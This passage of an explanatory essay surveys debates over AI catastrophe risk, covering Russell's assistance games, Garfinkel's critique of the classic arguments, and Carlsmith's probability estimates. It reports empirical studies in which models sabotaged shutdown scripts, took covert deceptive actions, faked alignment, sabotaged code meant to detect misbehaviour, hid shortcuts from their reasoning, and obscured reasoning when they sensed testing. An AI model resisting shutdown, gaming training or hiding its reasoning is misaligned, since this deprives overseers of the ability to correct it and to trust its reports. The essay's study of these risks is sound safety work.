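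Conflicts between people are harder still. If everyone had a loyal assistant, those who cared least about others would benefit most, and the assistants would find loopholes in any law against antisocial behaviour. If the machines served everyone equally, they might leave their owners and go to Somalia, where people need more help, so few customers would buy them. *Human Compatible* leaves open how machines should handle these conflicts. When Wiblin asked about animals, Russell thought people should give them more weight, but he saw no sense in building machines that cared more about animals than people do.

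### Dependence, and machines with experiences

Even machines that served people well could leave them too dependent to run their own lives. Russell said a well-designed machine would take this into account and sometimes refuse to help, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. He disliked the comparison because people don't want to be the machines' children.

Wiblin doubted that enfeeblement would be so serious, since people learn many things out of curiosity. Russell replied that curiosity depends on culture. He estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly because society would otherwise collapse. If machines did the work, that reason would disappear. Russell had no solution, but he wanted decades of research into childcare, elder care and other work that depends on empathy, where people might keep an advantage.

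Russell thought people had to keep control of machines, but if the machines were sentient and control meant unlimited suffering for them, people might have to abandon the whole project. Wiblin suggested designing machines that enjoyed serving people, but Russell objected that nobody would accept drugging humans into happy servitude. He could imagine giving machines more freedom, but only if people had something like mathematical grounds to trust them.

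### Where the proposal stands

The day before the interview, Russell sent his publisher a new edition of his textbook. In its opening chapters he tells students that the standard model is wrong, but he admitted that all the technical material still assumes it. He also said the three principles don't guarantee safety. The theory treats a machine's program as separate from the world, but a real machine could persuade someone to change its wiring.

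Of the methods in wide use, training on human feedback is the closest to Russell's proposal, because the company infers what people want from their choices. People compare answers from a language model, a second system learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the model towards answers that the second system scores highly. But the company then trains the model as if the learned score were the true objective. The model needn't keep track of how uncertain that score is, or treat the user as a partner who may be teaching it. Companies have commercial reasons to learn what customers want, and Garfinkel makes a similar point about alignment in general, but those reasons don't by themselves lead companies to build machines that stay uncertain about what people want.

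The most ambitious attempt at the full proposal is AssistanceZero, which Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and co-authors published in 2025. They built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant helps a person build something without being told which of more than 10^400 possible goals the person has. Their system adapts AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, by adding predictions of the person's actions and of the reward, which it uses to plan ahead. It beat standard reinforcement learning and imitation of human players, and people who worked with it needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings. This shows that assistance games can work at a much larger scale than before, but it does little to settle the dispute with Yudkowsky, because every goal in the game is an arrangement of blocks, and real human preferences are far harder to list.

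Meanwhile, theoretical work has made the off-switch result look less secure. Andrew Garber, Russell and co-authors studied games in which the machine has information the person lacks. They found that even when the person is perfectly rational, the machine can sometimes help them best by avoiding shutdown, because they might switch it off without knowing enough. Letting the two communicate a little can make the machine defer less.

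Researchers have also tested whether language models resist shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script, occasionally even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Others complied, and the results depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. When researchers at Google DeepMind made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared, which suggests that conflicting instructions caused much of it. The models may have resisted only to finish the task, which is still the behaviour Russell describes in his coffee example.

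## Does the classic argument for AI catastrophe hold up?

Garfinkel found the classic arguments convincing when he first came across them, but by the time of the interview he thought they had three gaps. They assume that a very powerful machine will appear suddenly. They also assume that people will first work out how to make the machine capable and then give it a goal, which they could easily get wrong. Finally, they conclude that the machine will probably have a dangerous goal because most possible goals are dangerous. Garfinkel thought these arguments gave weak reasons to expect a catastrophe, but he never argued that one was impossible.

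### A brain in a box

Garfinkel calls the sudden version the "brain in the box" scenario, in which one human-level system appears abruptly in a world that AI has barely changed. The progress he had seen was more gradual. Each year AI systems could do a few more of the things people do, and individual systems slowly became more general. If that continues, he told Lempel, the first machine that can do everything a person can will arrive in a world where other machines already do most of those things better.

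Gradual progress gives people time to learn from mistakes. A flawed AI system with a modest job would do limited damage, and its makers would find the flaw before they gave a similar system more power. Garfinkel acknowledged that people can ignore warnings, citing climate change, but he thought it was much better to see the climate changing over decades than to wake up one day and find it different.

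He put the chance of a very large jump below 10%. He also thought there was at least a one in three chance that change would eventually become radically faster, but less than a 5% chance that the shift would take two years or less. These estimates are compatible, because growth can become very fast without doing so overnight or inside a single project. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject in 2008, both expected much faster growth but disagreed about how sudden and concentrated it would be.

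One common reply is that evolution has already produced a jump, since humans dominate the planet despite having brains structured much like those of chimpanzees. A host raised this with Garfinkel in Hear This Idea's 2023 podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*. He accepted that progress has sped up before, but knew of no precedent for the leap in the classic arguments, which he compared to an economy growing a thousandfold in a day. The evolutionary case shows that a small difference in design can lead to a huge difference in power. But humans existed for hundreds of thousands of years before they built cities, so the case is much weaker evidence about speed.

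In the same interview he criticised the mechanism behind the jump. In the classic story, a machine becomes more capable as soon as it rewrites its own code. But a modern system's code mostly describes a training process, which then needs a lot of data, compute and time.

This criticism doesn't settle what happens when machines are good at AI research. The organiser of the AISafety.com Reading Group, who recorded 80 minutes of video in reply to the episode, noticed that Lempel had asked about this. Lempel told Garfinkel to suppose that narrow AI systems were good at programming AI, among other things, and Garfinkel answered with a broad point about science. Lempel later agreed that he should have pressed Garfinkel on it.

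It is also unclear how large a jump has to be before it is dangerous. In Garfinkel's *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, the forum thread he opened after the episode, a reader suggested that a lead of a few months might be enough if a general system could direct many narrow ones. Garfinkel said he was unsure how uneven progress would need to be. He also didn't expect rival machines to keep each other in check. If most of them were badly misaligned, people could no more rely on their rivalry for protection than gorillas can rely on wars between humans.

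### Dust and city planning

Garfinkel accepted Bostrom's orthogonality thesis but objected to what people inferred from it. He argued that the possibility of a clever machine with a terrible goal doesn't establish how likely engineers are to build one, and that in machine learning the same training shapes both what a system can do and what it tries to do.

Garfinkel asked people to imagine a house-cleaning robot that earns reward only for removing dust. This is a bad objective because it leaves out the furniture and everything else the owner cares about. But the robot would start doing stupid things early in training. He thought its makers would probably notice before it had learned to use a door knob in simulation, and long before it could take over the world.

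An AI city planner is a harder case, because a plan can look sensible and still have faults that make a city worse twenty years later. Garfinkel's answer was that nobody could write a formula for a good city. Before companies could sell such a planner, they would have to make some progress on alignment by developing ways for machines to learn what people want. This is a good reason to doubt the paperclip story, but it is less reassuring about a planner trained on people's judgements, since the people judging the plans might miss the same faults.

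A participant in the thread offered GPT-3 as a counterexample, because it seemed to have acquired its abilities before people worked out how to make it do what they wanted. Garfinkel replied that GPT-3 already had a goal of sorts, which was to produce text that would not look out of place on the internet. To make it write better novels than people do, its makers would have to change both its abilities and its goal, and they couldn't write a formula for a good novel.

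Both the participant and Garfinkel had a point. Companies have since made language models roughly as the participant described, with a long stage of text prediction supplying most of the ability and later stages shaping behaviour. But the raw text predictors were awkward to use, and training on human feedback helped turn them into products, as Garfinkel's argument about incentives would suggest.

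The participant also pointed out that a close link between goals and abilities could make things worse, because people might know what goal they wanted but find that their methods could only produce capable machines with some other goal. Garfinkel agreed that this was possible but wasn't very worried, because nobody sane would knowingly release a machine that would kill them. The remaining risks were that a state might build one as a deterrent, or that a group might use one to destroy the world. He thought both were unlikely, since a weapon that kills its owner is a poor deterrent, few people want everyone dead, and the first such machines would probably take enormous resources to build.

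### Open windows

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most possible goals. Garfinkel thought it might well be true, but that it was a poor way to predict what engineers would make. For example, most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open. If a plane has 100 windows, each open or closed, only one of the 2^100 combinations has every window closed. Airlines still fly planes with every window closed, because engineers don't choose designs at random.

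In 2023 he gave an example closer to machine learning. Suppose someone trains a toy train to stop just before a fork in the track by correcting it whenever it stops too early or too late. If a million more forks are then added beyond the first, some leading to Antarctica, almost every possible destination is past the stopping point, but teaching the train to stop there is no harder than before.

The important question is then which designs the process tends to select. The aeroplane comparison makes selecting a safe design look easier than it is for AI, because anyone can see whether a plane's window is open. Engineers who train a neural network don't choose its inner workings and can't easily inspect them. They reward good behaviour and keep whatever network produces it. If a dangerous network and a safe one behave identically during training, they earn the same reward.

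### Goals that nobody chose

Mesa-optimisation is the possibility that training produces a system with goals of its own that differ from what it was trained for. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and co-authors, sets out the argument, using evolution as the main analogy. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans want food, sex and company, and many use contraception. A machine trained in mazes where the exit is always green might learn to look for green things. It would do perfectly in training but go wrong in a maze with a green wall.

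A more capable system might also understand that it was in training. If it wanted to keep its goal, it would have a reason to behave well until training ended. This leads to Bostrom's treacherous turn even if nobody wrote down a bad objective, so the dust example doesn't rule it out.

Garfinkel found this argument the least clear of those he discussed. Almost nobody had written about it at length, and he said there were no examples yet of trained systems with hidden, divergent goals. He also thought a system might have the wrong goals because it was still too crude to represent what its makers want, and that more training might bring it closer.

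In the thread, he predicted that if current methods tended to produce deceptive machines, people would first see "some failed or non-catastrophic acts of deception." He added that this depended on progress being fairly continuous.

By 2023 Garfinkel had put the disagreement in terms of human feedback. Suppose a company penalises a system every time it does anything violent or deceptive. The system might stop doing such things, or it might learn to avoid them only when somebody could stop or punish it. Garfinkel thought people underrated the first possibility, though he told Hear This Idea that he would "absolutely not recommend" relying on it. A deceptive system would also need an opportunity to act, and by then people might have other AI systems to help defend them.

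### How people responded

Many safety researchers agreed with much of this. The summary in Rohin Shah's newsletter accepted most of the criticisms and called mesa-optimisation the best current case for worrying. It also suggested thinking of AI as a new intelligent species as well as a new technology, since humans have driven less intelligent species extinct. Shah agreed "pretty strongly" but thought Garfinkel was partly answering a different argument. Garfinkel reasoned from current machine learning, while the classic arguments include the claim that any superintelligent system must pursue goals, however people build it. Someone who accepts this claim can reply that if today's methods don't produce systems that pursue goals, they won't produce superintelligence either.

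The reading group's main complaint was that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacked don't appear in *Superintelligence* or in the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. This is hard to check from a spoken interview, which rarely refers to particular passages. Lempel pointed to Garfinkel's written versions, which are more careful.

A forum commenter argued that the classic arguments were overextended rather than wrong. The commenter saw orthogonality, instrumental convergence and eventual fast progress as parts of any good argument about AI risk, and thought people had mistaken a rough outline for a complete argument. Garfinkel largely agreed about orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and said the mistake lay in the conclusions people drew from them. He didn't agree about speed. If growth is unlikely to rise suddenly and locally, the classic arguments have a false premise as well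 as a gap in their reasoning.

Little direct evidence shows how many minds the episode changed. One listener wrote that they had lowered their estimate of the chance of a takeoff lasting under six months this century from 10–30% to 5–20%. 80,000 Hours later rebroadcast the episode. Garfinkel believed that opinion in the movement had already been shifting for two or three years, partly because of a 2018 essay in which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued against expecting a fast takeoff. He thought most established safety researchers had moved on from the classic arguments, which by 2020 had more influence on people outside the field who were choosing careers.

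Garfinkel still wanted the field to grow. In 2020 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1–1%, which he considered more than enough to justify a lot of work. In 2023 he gave a figure in the low to middle single digits of percent, but warned that his method wasn't solid. He expected the arguments to look weaker after more scrutiny. But he saw perhaps a 10% chance that somebody would fill the gaps and show that the danger was extremely high, and a chance like that can account for most of a person's concern even if they find the argument unconvincing.

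His reasons for giving safety priority were mostly practical. He thought it more likely, for instance, that automation would damage democracy by making most people's work worthless, but he could see what to do about unsafe machines. Nobody wants a machine that disobeys everyone, so if researchers find reliable ways to make AI safe, or to detect when it isn't, most developers will use them. Competition makes agreement on many other problems much harder.

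### Fuller versions of the argument

Garfinkel had complained that the newer arguments existed mainly as blog posts. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published a long report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Garfinkel reviewed. Carlsmith split the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones held:

| Step | Probability |
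|---|---|
| People can build capable AI systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the dangerous ones seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| Losing control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

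Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. None of the steps requires a sudden jump. The third step covers most of what Garfinkel had found missing, because it concerns what engineers are likely to build and release. Carlsmith thought this step was more likely false than true.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a much more pessimistic version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so training gives only loose control over the goals those systems end up with. They also argue that experience with weaker systems won't be enough, because methods tested on systems too weak to take over must work the first time on one that is strong enough. Garfinkel expected the problems to show up in the many systems of intermediate strength. The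 dispute is now largely about whether lessons from those systems will apply to stronger ones.

### The warnings arrived

There are now many examples of AI systems deceiving people, and none has caused a catastrophe. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in 13% of test runs, and in 0.4% after the researchers trained it to reason about rules against deception. But the models' reasoning often included statements that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that covert actions were less common when it did. Part of the improvement may disappear outside the tests.

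Later that year Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something closer to the hidden goals that Garfinkel had said nobody had found. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but without being trained to, it also began to reason about malicious goals, pretend to be aligned and sabotage code meant to detect misbehaviour. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. This looks like the worse of the two outcomes Garfinkel described in 2023, although the model's good behaviour depended on where it had received feedback, not on whether it could get away with harm. The researchers had also deliberately set up the conditions for cheating.

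One remedy they found was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared, apparently because the model no longer associated cheating with being bad.

Correcting a model can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the problem was getting better. Google cited the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

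In April 2026 Wiblin devoted an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could tell when it was being tested and could obscure its reasoning. He thought its results might be great news for alignment, but he also thought three problems prevented anyone from taking them at face value.

So Garfinkel was right that lesser deceptions would come first. Developers also responded to them by studying the failures, publishing many of them and changing their training. It is less clear that they have solved the underlying problem. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that in July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because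 the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, the margin of safety will shrink as the models become more capable, unless safeguards and alignment training improve too.

### A gradual start and a fast finish

Garfinkel remarked that short timelines imply a jump in AI's capabilities. If AI can do only a small part of people's work today, it has to improve quickly to do all of it in a few years. In 2020, a forecast of human-level AI by 2027 would have implied very rapid progress.

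The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects something close to that. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial, deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

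The world has had six years of increasingly general language models, and a machine that reached that level in 2027 would join many capable ones already in use, so this isn't a "brain in a box" scenario. But the forecast conflicts with Garfinkel's view that a shift to radically faster change would almost certainly take more than two years. He had assumed that gradual progress would bring both early warnings and time to respond. If the forecasters are right, people have had the warnings but may have only months between the last systems they can safely learn from and the first they can't control.
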